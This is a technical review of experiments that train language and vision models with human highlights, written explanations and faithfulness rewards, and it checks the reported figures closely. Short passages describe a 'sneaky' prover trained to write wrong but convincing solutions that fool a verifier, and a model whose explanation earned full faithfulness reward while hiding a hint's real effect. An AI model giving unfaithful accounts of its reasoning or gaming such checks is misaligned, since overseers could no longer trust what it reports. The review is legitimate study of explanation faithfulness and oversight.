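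In the table, "weighted" training adds the penalty to the task loss as usual, while "limited" training forces the penalty close to its minimum. The five middle columns give the AUC of each map on SST, which is 100 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one and about 50 when the ranking is random. The last two columns give macro F1 on SST and the average F1 over Movies, Yelp, IMDb and Amazon.

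| Penalised map | Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient | ALTI | DecompX | SST | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.36 | 90.13 |
| Attention | Weighted | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.33 | 91.04 |
| Rollout | Weighted | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.09 | 90.88 |
| Gradient | Weighted | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.13 | 90.36 |
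| Attention | Limited | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 89.79 |
| Rollout | Limited | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 88.15 |
| Gradient | Limited | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 82.02 |

The weighted penalty on attention raised the AUC of the attention map from 35.6 to 78.6. The AUC of the ALTI map rose by 5.5 points, and those of the other maps hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues examined attention layer by layer and found that it had become more human-like only in the top layer.

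This is possible because a transformer's lower layers mix information between words. By the top layer, the numbers at the position of "dreadful" may also carry information about the film's title, so the model can put its top-layer attention on "dreadful" and still use the title. Its attention map then matches the human highlight but has little fidelity.

Global maps allow less of this, but they barely changed under weighted training. Training on the penalty alone reduced the rollout penalty to 0.032, whereas training on both losses left it at 0.064. Ferreira and colleagues tuned these models for classification performance, which favoured settings where the penalty had little effect.

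Performance on unseen data still rose slightly. For the attention penalty, a one-sided Welch's t-test on the reported averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.01 on Yelp and 0.06 on Movies. Much of the gain came from fewer bad runs, and the spread on Movies fell from 4.38 to 2.44. The three-run results of Joshi and colleagues had suggested this benefit, and 15 runs make it more credible. But most of the other maps stayed the same, so the gain is unlikely to come from the model relying more on the highlighted words.

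### Forcing the model to use the highlighted words

To find out whether more reliance would help, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a limit on the penalty:

$$\min\ L_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}} \le b$$

The limit $b$ was set close to the lowest penalty the model could reach when trained on the penalty alone. Applying this limit to rollout raised the AUC of every map, including ALTI and DecompX, and changed layers throughout the network. It also lowered F1 by about 3 points on SST and 2 on unseen data. When the limit was applied to gradient maps, F1 on Movies fell from 91.01 to 75.80, with a spread of 15 points. Applying it to attention again left rollout and DecompX almost unchanged.

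The models that relied more on the highlighted words were less accurate, and the models that gained accuracy showed little sign of relying on those words more. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of the gains, although it doesn't rule out a benefit from moderate reliance. A limit near the minimum requires almost exact agreement with a highlight that weights every marked word equally, which can force a model to discard good evidence. A looser limit might reduce accuracy less.

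The researchers also could not identify the best runs by how human their maps looked. Plausibility had no clear correlation with F1 on unseen data, whether they measured plausibility on the training domain or on the unseen reviews. All these results come from one model and one task, sentiment classification.

### Are the highlighted words enough?

Relying on the highlighted words can only help if they carry the information that determines the label. The sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues measures this by removing everything else:

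$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the highlight alone and $y$ is the label. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.97 for "the film was truly dreadful", 0.95 for "truly dreadful" and 0.50 for "truly". The score is 0.02 for the two-word highlight and 0.47 for "truly" alone, so a lower score means the highlight is more sufficient. The score is negative when the surrounding words lower the probability the classifier gives to the label.

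Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficient highlights make better training signals. They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets, covering argument detection, sentiment, hate speech, inference and two grammatical or naming tasks. The penalty was the binary cross-entropy between the human highlight and the last layer's attention weights.

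The penalty raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, roughly as expected if it had no effect. About ten of these gains were consistent across runs under a bootstrap test, and half of the ten were for BERT. Each combination had only three runs, so even these gains are uncertain. The clearest gain was in argument detection, where BERT's F1 rose by 14% on topics not seen in training and by 1% on topics seen in training. None of the other three models improved on the unseen topics.

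Sufficiency did not predict where the penalty would help. For BERT, tasks with more sufficient highlights (lower scores) tended to gain more, but the correlation between score and gain was based on only six tasks and was not significant (−0.49, p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no relationship. The score also depends as much on the model as on the highlight. The same human highlights had positive average scores with BERT and mostly negative ones with ModernBERT, a newer model of similar design.

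For individual examples, the pattern was the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. On the task where the penalty helped BERT most, the penalised model was 62 points more accurate on the tenth of examples with the least sufficient highlights than on the tenth with the most sufficient. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the sufficiency score mostly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and rename it "contextual impact".

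Much of this pattern may follow from the formula. If $y$ is the correct label, a score of 0.6 is possible only when the model gives that label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so the prediction is right. A score of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 0.4, so in a two-label task the prediction is wrong. The penalised version of the model will usually make similar predictions. Comparing accuracy at the two extremes is therefore weak evidence of which highlights a model learns more from.

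A fairer comparison keeps the examples and labels fixed and changes only the highlights. Kamp and colleagues did this with hate speech data in which several people had marked each post. The union of the annotators' highlights was more sufficient than only the words that everyone marked, and the penalty usually produced a larger gain with the union. This supports the original hypothesis, but the union also contains more words, and using it slightly lowered accuracy on Muscato and colleagues' English data.

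### Models that read only what they select

A model trained with a penalty on attention can still rely on words that people didn't highlight. A select-then-predict model prevents much of this. Its selector, trained directly on human highlights, chooses part of the passage, and its predictor sees only that part. The predictor can still use the wrong words within a selected sentence, but it can't use a sentence that the selector left out.

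Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested such models by inserting a distracting sentence into each passage without changing the correct answer. In FEVER, models judge whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the inserted sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". MultiRC questions need evidence from several sentences, and SQuAD questions need a short answer from the passage. SQuAD has no human highlights, so the sentence containing the answer served as the evidence.

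The table gives accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and F1 for SQuAD. Attacked scores are averages over insertions at the start and end of the passage.

| Data | Evidence marked in training | Original | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | No | 87.8 | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| FEVER | Yes | 90.2 | 81.4 | 8.8 |
| MultiRC | No | 65.4 | 63.6 | 1.8 |
| MultiRC | Yes | 68.7 | 63.7 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD | No | 77.1 | 56.5 | 20.6 |
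| SQuAD | Yes | 86.5 | 56.5 | 30.0 |

Training on marked evidence improved scores on the original inputs by 2.4 to 9.4 points. On the attacked inputs, it produced no gain on MultiRC or SQuAD and a small loss on FEVER. Chen and colleagues emphasise that models trained this way lost more points under attack, but this is partly because they started with higher scores.

For FEVER, the result depends on where the distracting sentence is inserted. When it was at the start, supervision with marked evidence raised accuracy under attack from 83.0 to 84.9. Combined with the average in the table, this would imply an accuracy of 77.9 for the supervised model when the sentence is at the end. But Chen and colleagues write that attacks at the start do more damage, so the two sets of figures may come from different test data.

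The selected sentences help explain why the gain disappeared. On MultiRC, supervision raised the F1 score between selected and human evidence from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of inserted sentences that the selector chose from 35.8% to 58.7%. On FEVER, with the attack at the start, supervision increased how often the selector chose the correct evidence from 66% to 88% of cases, and how often it chose the attack from 56% to 88%. The share of cases in which it chose the evidence but not the attack fell from 32% to 11%. The supervised model was most accurate in these cases, at 92.4%, compared with 85.5% when it selected both.

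The evidence people highlight for a claim often repeats the claim's wording, and the attack sentences imitate that wording. The selector may have learned to choose sentences that resemble the claim without learning to reject those about somebody else. Overlap with human highlights would improve even so, and measuring it would not reveal this failure.

Training the selector to ignore irrelevant text worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, accuracy under attack rose from 81.4 to 86.1 with human evidence and from 82.6 to 87.0 without it. The random sentences required no annotation, and they helped even though they were unrelated to the claims and the attacks were related to them.

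### Better evidence without a better answer

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, used a stricter design in which the model attempts the task once for each sentence and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. Without human highlights, it learns to give high confidence to the sentences that best help it solve the task. Adding highlights shows whether the sentences people chose are more useful to the model than those it finds by itself.

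On MultiRC, training with highlights raised the F1 score for selected evidence from 21.4 to 46.1 and average accuracy from 66.8 to 69.1. But one of the three unsupervised runs performed poorly, and Glockner and colleagues conclude that supervision made training more stable without raising the best accuracy the model could reach. On FEVER, evidence F1 rose from 79.7 to 91.9, while accuracy rose only from 90.1 to 90.7.

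On MultiRC, supervision mainly changed which sentences the model selected for wrong answers. For candidate answers that the model correctly rejected, it raised the share of selected sentences that were human evidence from 36.2% to 80.3%. For correctly accepted answers, the share rose only from 79.4% to 86.5%. A model can reject an answer simply because nothing in the passage supports it. When the researchers deleted all the human evidence, an ordinary BERT classifier still rejected 81.8% of the false answers but accepted only 28.4% of the true ones. Selecting the human evidence when rejecting an answer made the explanation more plausible, but the task did not require it.

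Highlights did improve accuracy on film reviews, from 60.6 to 85.8. A negative review may contain several sentences of praise, so a model that classifies it from one sentence has to select one that gives the overall verdict. A standard BERT classifier given the whole review still scored higher, at 90.1. The highlights helped recover information lost by limiting the model to one sentence.

There is also weak evidence that supervision improves generalisation. On a version of FEVER where the claim alone gives no clue to the label, supervision raised F1 from 65.1 to 67.8. The spread over three runs was 3.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

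### Random and irrelevant cues

Anything that disrupts a model's shortcuts may improve its accuracy on shifted data, regardless of what humans highlighted. A direct control is to keep the penalty but replace the human highlights with meaningless ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did this for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images and human cues mark the relevant regions, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*.

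Their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, has different answer frequencies in its training and test data. If "two" were the usual answer to "how many" questions in training, a model that had learned to guess "two" without looking at the image would do badly on the test data. The researchers examined two penalties. HINT compares the model's ranking of image regions by importance with people's ranking. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the most influential region supports a wrong answer more than the correct one.

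They then replaced the human importance scores with inverted scores, which gave the least relevant regions the highest scores, or with random numbers. In one version, they drew new random numbers on every pass through the training data, so the model never had a stable target. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset whose answer frequencies do not shift.

| Cues | HINT, shifted test | SCR, shifted test | HINT, training | SCR, training | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
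|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Meaningless cues raised test accuracy by 8 to 9 points, as much as human cues did. No difference between types of cue was statistically significant, and models trained with human and meaningless cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of test questions. Training accuracy fell in every case. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the penalties work by making the model rely less on how common each answer was in training, which improves accuracy when those frequencies change at test time but otherwise reduces it.

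They confirmed this with a penalty that uses no cues at all:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, a) + \mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

The first term trains the answer scores $p$ towards the correct answer $a$. The second pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying the second term to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9 and reduced training accuracy less than HINT or SCR did.

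With human cues, HINT's most influential region was among the three most relevant for 29.76% of correct answers, a higher share than with meaningless cues. HINT's accuracy on VQAv2 also fell by about 2 points less with human cues than with random ones. Human cues therefore seem to have slightly shifted what the model relied on, but the gain on VQA-CPv2 did not depend on that shift.

The attention penalty on film reviews similarly improves results on unseen data while doing little to change what the model relies on. Comparison with an unpenalised baseline, such as the one in *ER-TEST*, can't show whether the improvement comes from the human information or from the disruption the penalty causes, because the baseline lacks both.

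### When accurate cues do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) responded to this result in *VisFIS* with a method that combines the penalty on attribution maps with training on altered images. The model must answer correctly when only the important regions remain, and spread its probability evenly over the answers when only unimportant ones remain. A further penalty lowers the importance of unmarked regions. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the method improved accuracy on shifted data by up to 4.7 points over strong baselines. Random cues did not produce the improvement, so the method passes the control.

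The altered images may make the difference, because a model can't use a region that is missing from the image. Ying and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when the maps were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. As with film reviews, measures of whether a model used the right evidence predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than ordinary accuracy did.

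Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments gave these penalties little chance to work. The models received lists of objects detected in each image. In GQA, a large dataset of template-based questions, all the relevant objects were correctly identified for only 30% of the training questions. The usual method of marking objects as relevant also relied on location alone, and more than half of the objects it marked were irrelevant.

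Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested on shifted questions for which the model had everything it needed. The gain from VisFIS rose from 1.7 points to 6.3. When they kept the corrected objects but chose the cues by location, the gain was 3.9 points. Comparing the gains of 6.3 and 3.9 is a partial control because only the accuracy of the cues differs, and it suggests that the cues' content matters. However, correcting the objects raised accuracy by 6.6 points even without a penalty. On VQA-HAT, where the cues come from people uncovering blurred images with a mouse, the corrections did not consistently help.

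Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tried a similar control on text, using written explanations, in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Models trained on shuffled explanations were generally less robust to misleading patterns than models trained on the real ones, except on HANS. The content of the explanations therefore had some effect, but writing a sentence is a different task from matching a highlight. An equivalent test for highlights would mark the same number of words at random in each training review and keep the penalty weight unchanged. If the models still had fewer bad runs on unseen reviews, that benefit would not come from the human highlights.

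## Training experiments with written explanations

How a constraint affects accuracy depends partly on whether the answer is predicted from the explanation. If a classifier receives only the explanation as input, constraining the wording also limits the information the classifier can get from it. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the constraint can affect accuracy only through the weights that both tasks share.

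### Text that a classifier has to use

In 2020, Latcinnik and Berant tested their generator, based on the language model XLNet, on CommonsenseQA, which has about 12,000 everyday questions with five possible answers each. In the stricter of two arrangements, the only classifier is the simple one that does not receive the question. It compares the numbers that represent each generated word with those for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest average similarity. The looser arrangement adds a second classifier, as large as the generator, that receives both the question and the generated words.

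Besides the KL and repetition penalties, the researchers tried top-K sampling. The generator made a single prediction, rather than writing word by word, and passed on its K most probable words, which are always distinct. For comparison, the researchers also trained supervised generators to write the correct answer.

The human rating in the table runs from 0 (not reasonable) to 1 (reasonable). "Text blanked" gives the accuracy of the large classifier when it receives the question but no generated words.

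| Generated text | Accuracy, text only | Repeated words | Accuracy, text and question | Text blanked | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words | 54.0 | 63% | 69.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Three words, KL | 51.3 | 42% | 70.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Three words, KL and repetition penalty | 49.0 | 19% | 70.0 | 65.0 | 0.72 |
| Top 3 words | 58.0 | – | 70.0 | 60.4 | – |
| Top 5 words | 56.2 | – | 70.9 | 60.7 | 0.74 |
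| Supervised, three words | 50.8 | 0.9% | 66.7 | 56.6 | 0.60 |
| Supervised, up to 30 words | – | – | 66.7 | 48.4 | 0.55 |

When the classifier received only the text, the KL term reduced accuracy by 2.7 points, and adding the repetition penalty reduced it by another 2.3. For five-word texts, the reductions were only 0.6 and 1.5 points, and the share of repeated words fell from 78% to 68% with the KL term and to 14% with the penalty added. The penalty missed some repeated words that were spelled differently, as in "bath Bath pool". Top-K sampling shows that avoiding repetition need not reduce accuracy, but its output is a list of words such as "band orchestra music concert sing".

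With the large classifier, the same constraints did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 69 to 71 with every generator trained on the task, about the same as for an ordinary classifier without generated text (71.0). Blanking the text lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, which Latcinnik and Berant take as evidence that the classifier uses it. The drop probably overstates how much the classifier relies on the text, because the classifier had never trained on blank text.

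The simple classifier seems to have done more than the KL term to keep the words meaningful. Without the classifier, accuracy was 70.0 whether or not the text was blank, and the generated words were meaningless. Latcinnik and Berant were surprised that the KL term did not produce more coherent phrases, and suggest that language models' tendency to repeat themselves may be why. The KL term raised accuracy on unseen science questions from 35.7 to 38.4, but accuracy was 36.4 when the repetition penalty was added. The tables don't report variation between runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

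Six graduate students rated the generated text for 50 questions. They did not rate the unconstrained text or the text with KL alone, so the ratings can't show whether KL improved quality. The supervised generators produced more natural phrases but scored lower because the students judged whether the words made sense for the question, which is closer to plausibility than to readability.

Latcinnik and Berant also scored samples of the top-5 output themselves. The explanations averaged 0.94 when both classifiers were right and 0.21 when both were wrong, so an unreasonable explanation was a useful sign of a wrong answer. The highlights in *REFER* were a much weaker sign.

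### Rewarding agreement with a rating

Zhao and colleagues took their explainer, which had been trained on reviews, and rewarded it for the mutual information between its explanations and the restaurants' ratings. Mutual information, which they estimated with a separate network, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They then added a KL term, and finally an entropy term that rewards the explainer for spreading its probability over more words.

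In the table, BLEU-4 is the ordinary BLEU score against real reviews, and BLEU-1 uses only single words. "Rating recovered" is how often a sentiment classifier correctly identified the one-to-five-star rating from the explanation alone.

| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Mutual information, normalised | Rating recovered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 10.89 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 51.58% | – |
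| Mutual information | 7.20 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 85.11% | "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious" |
| With KL | 9.71 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 77.81% | "Amazing food" |
| With KL and entropy | 12.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 81.84% | "The food is amazing and the service is top notch" |

Without a constraint, the generator learned to produce strings of adjectives, which were enough to identify the rating. The KL term stopped the repetition, but it lowered the recovery of ratings by 7 points and made the text very short. BLEU-4 even fell, because a two-word explanation has no three- or four-word sequences to match. Adding the entropy term restored full sentences and regained more than half of the 7 points. The final text shared more single words with real reviews than the starting model's text did, but its BLEU-4 was still lower.

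The same thing happened when the reward was for describing an assigned feature of the restaurant. Unconstrained training produced "Sauce sauce good and sauce sauce great sauce sauce", and 90% of explanations named their assigned feature. The figure was 77% with the KL term alone, 85% with both terms, and 34% for the starting model.

These percentages describe only the explanations. The ratings were fixed before the generator wrote anything, so the experiment can't show whether readable explanations make a recommender less accurate.

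Zhao and colleagues asked 25 people to choose the better of two restaurants from explanations alone. When the ratings differed by one star, participants chose the higher-rated restaurant 68% of the time with explanations from the fully trained model, 31% with those from the starting model and 30% with real reviews. The two lower figures are odd for a choice between two options, unless participants could decline to choose. Still, the large gap suggests that resembling a human review does little to make an explanation useful for this decision. Participants saw only the version with all three terms, so we can't tell from their choices how much the KL term helped.

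For ratings, the researchers set the weights of the terms by hand. For features, they used a rule that updates each weight during training:

$$\gamma_k(t) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\pi_k(t-2)}{\pi_k(t-1)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the value of reward $k$, and τ controls how strongly the weights react. If a positive reward halves, the ratio is 2 and its weight rises, as intended. But the KL reward is negative, so if the divergence doubles from 1 to 2, the reward goes from −1 to −2, the ratio is one half and the weight falls. As printed, the rule therefore loosens the constraint as the text drifts. The rule still improved the results, raising BLEU-1 from 8.11 to 12.37, apparently by steadying the entropy term.

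### Training for fidelity

Training for fidelity requires a signal from the model's own behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, obtained one by blanking out each word of an input in turn. They used the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction as the target explanation.

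One study trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model Tulu-2 to explain their predictions in three formats. The model either named the influential word, rewrote the input with that word blanked out, or replaced the word to change the predicted label. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the input accordingly changed the model's prediction. By this measure, explanations became more faithful in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and format. Training on correct labels instead produced little improvement, so the gains came from training on the explanations.

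The table shows the results for naming a word. SNLI is the inference dataset that e-SNLI builds on, and the task in AGNews is to identify the topic of a news headline.

| Model | Task | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B | SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B | AGNews | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
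| 13B | Sentiment | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B | SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B | AGNews | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The trained model's fidelity of 30% was close to the maximum, because most predictions don't depend on any single word. On a sample of sentiment examples, blanking out the most influential word changed the untrained 7B model's prediction only 34% of the time. With two possible labels, blanking out any other single word should not change the prediction more often.

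Doi and colleagues' figures show large losses in task accuracy, although they report no significant drop. Accuracy on SNLI fell in all three formats for both models, and accuracy on AGNews fell by almost 22 points when the models learned to name a word. These losses also make the fidelity gains harder to interpret. If a classifier becomes less certain, removing any word will change its prediction more easily, so its fidelity score rises even if its explanations are no better. Blanking out a random word before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this uncertainty.

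Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. When the 13B model was trained to name one word in sentiment examples, its fidelity rose by 7 points on SNLI and 4 on AGNews. It also improved at the two formats it had not practised. Models trained on the other formats did poorly on new tasks. The training did not reward readable prose, and a one-word explanation is too short to show much good or bad style.

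Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations written in full sentences. They inserted either a random word, such as "secretly", or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that changed the model's answer, or if it left out one that didn't.

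The researchers measured fidelity as the correlation, across a dataset, between an insertion's influence on the model and its mention in the explanation. Fidelity is zero when a model always or never mentions the insertion. They trained the models on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations, and tested them on these and on two datasets not used in training.

| Model | Insertion | Before | After | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
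|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hint | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 8B | Hint | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but the correlation for random words stayed below 0.1. They also report that training Llama on random words gave a correlation of 0.178 on hints, and suggest that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure. However, their results table gives 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for a model trained on hints and tested on random words.

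Checking whether an explanation mentions the added word is a weak test of its honesty. In one example, a character called Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Adding "tutorially" to one of the options changed Llama's answer from giving organised directions to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model then explained that Remy would proceed "without needing to make sure the directions were accurate" or giving them "in a tutorially organized fashion". This explanation contradicts the chosen answer and omits the added word's effect on it, but still earned the full reward because it contains the word.

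Cheah and colleagues list no KL weight or other constraint on style among their settings. Explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to contain an unwanted mention, but the researchers warn that shortening may also remove context that a human overseer needs. They found no increase in copying from the question.

They did not measure the change in task accuracy or ask people to judge the explanations. They also determined only once, using the untrained model, which insertions mattered. If training changed the model's decisions, the model was sometimes rewarded for describing influences that no longer existed.

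### The accuracy cost of readable reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so constraining that text can also make them worse at solving the problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on primary-school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. The models became highly accurate, but their solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human judges, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Part of this decline may be because there was more to read.

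The remedy was a game between two models. A small verifier learns to recognise correct solutions, while a larger prover writes solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful solution should be correct, and a sneaky one should be wrong but convincing. If the verifier gives a solution an above-average score, the prover gains the difference between that score and the average when the solution fits its role, and loses the same amount when it doesn't. Below-average solutions receive −1 in either role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

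By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the model's solutions before training. The prover's accuracy was substantially higher than at the start, but lower than after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". The constraint is on how easily a weaker model can check a solution, so the text doesn't have to resemble human writing or faithfully describe how the model found the solution.

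Every run used a KL penalty towards the starting model, which had been trained on human-written mathematics. The text from the correctness-only run still became unintelligible. The penalty weight was small and the same for every method, so this result shows only that a weak KL penalty was not enough to keep the text intelligible.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the loss in accuracy. One model could reason in whatever form works best while another rewrites the solution for people. This might preserve most of the accuracy. The rewritten solution would be readable, but it would be a separate justification that might not reflect the original reasoning.

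The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a similar problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and for following a required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek had skipped training on human examples because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

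R1-Zero also had a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 26 rounds, which could reduce the effective weight to about 0.00004. A penalty that weak can't have kept the text close to the original model's style.

For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

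DeepSeek adds the share of target-language words directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, raising that share by 10 percentage points adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 points. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward slightly reduced performance, and DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable text.

The language reward constrains very little, since nonsense written entirely in English would receive the maximum score. R1's readability must also come partly from its earlier training on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, notes that these included R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected. This earlier stage is closer to training on human explanations than the language reward is, but the reported loss in performance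 concerns only the reward.

### What the experiments varied

The sizes of these drops in accuracy can't be compared across studies because each study changed something different. The table lists what shaped the written explanations, how much weight it was given and what the researchers varied.

| Study | What shaped the text | Weight | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latcinnik and Berant | KL and repetition penalties | One setting each | Penalties on or off, length of text |
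| Zhao and colleagues | KL and entropy terms | Set by hand or by rule | Terms on or off |
| Doi and colleagues | Examples built from the model's behaviour | Five for every ordinary training example | Format of the explanation |
| Cheah and colleagues | Reward for correct mentions | No competing term | Kind of insertion |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Score from a small verifier | One KL weight throughout | Reward, size of verifier |
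| *DeepSeek-R1* | Share of words in the target language | Added at full strength | Reward on or off |

None of the main results comes from varying the penalty weight systematically, so they don't give a trade-off curve between accuracy and readability. Latcinnik and Berant's three-word texts give two points for the KL penalty, an accuracy of 54.0 with 63% repeated words and an accuracy of 51.3 with 42%. Half the weight might have removed almost as much repetition without lowering accuracy, or it might have had no effect. The formula for the KL optimum suggests that changes between such points could be sharp.

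Kirchner and colleagues come closest to varying the strength of a constraint, by training provers with verifiers of different sizes. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier produced weak provers with unreadable solutions, while one as large as the prover produced accurate provers whose solutions were also unreadable. But changing the verifier also changes what counts as a convincing solution, and the researchers did not retune the other settings for each size. To test whether a KL penalty alone could have kept the mathematics readable, they would need to repeat the correctness-only run with several larger penalty weights and have people judge the solutions from each.

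## Audits of models that put activations into words

A written solution to a mathematics problem is accurate if it reaches the right answer. The accuracy of a natural language autoencoder can mean either how closely the activation rebuilt from its text matches the original or how many of the text's claims are true. The reconstruction reward measures only how closely the activations match.

### How the autoencoder learns

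Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves from copies of the model they want to study, the target model. Each training step has four parts:

1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers save its activation at one token. For the Claude models they used a layer two thirds of the way through the network. They rescale every activation to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target model, reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one word in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
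3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the explanation. A learned linear map turns its final state into a guess at the original activation.
4. The squared distance between the guess and the original trains both halves. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

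The researchers report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The trained autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

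### Two devices that keep the text readable

The first device is a warm start, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training on the texts by Claude Opus 4.5. They do this because a copy of the target model has had no training on activations in place of words, and at first writes nonsense when given one. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's text. This training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE increased.

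Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words of a passage, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage stops. They accept that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases. An explanation may also sound like a report of a model's thoughts partly because the researchers asked Claude to write that way.

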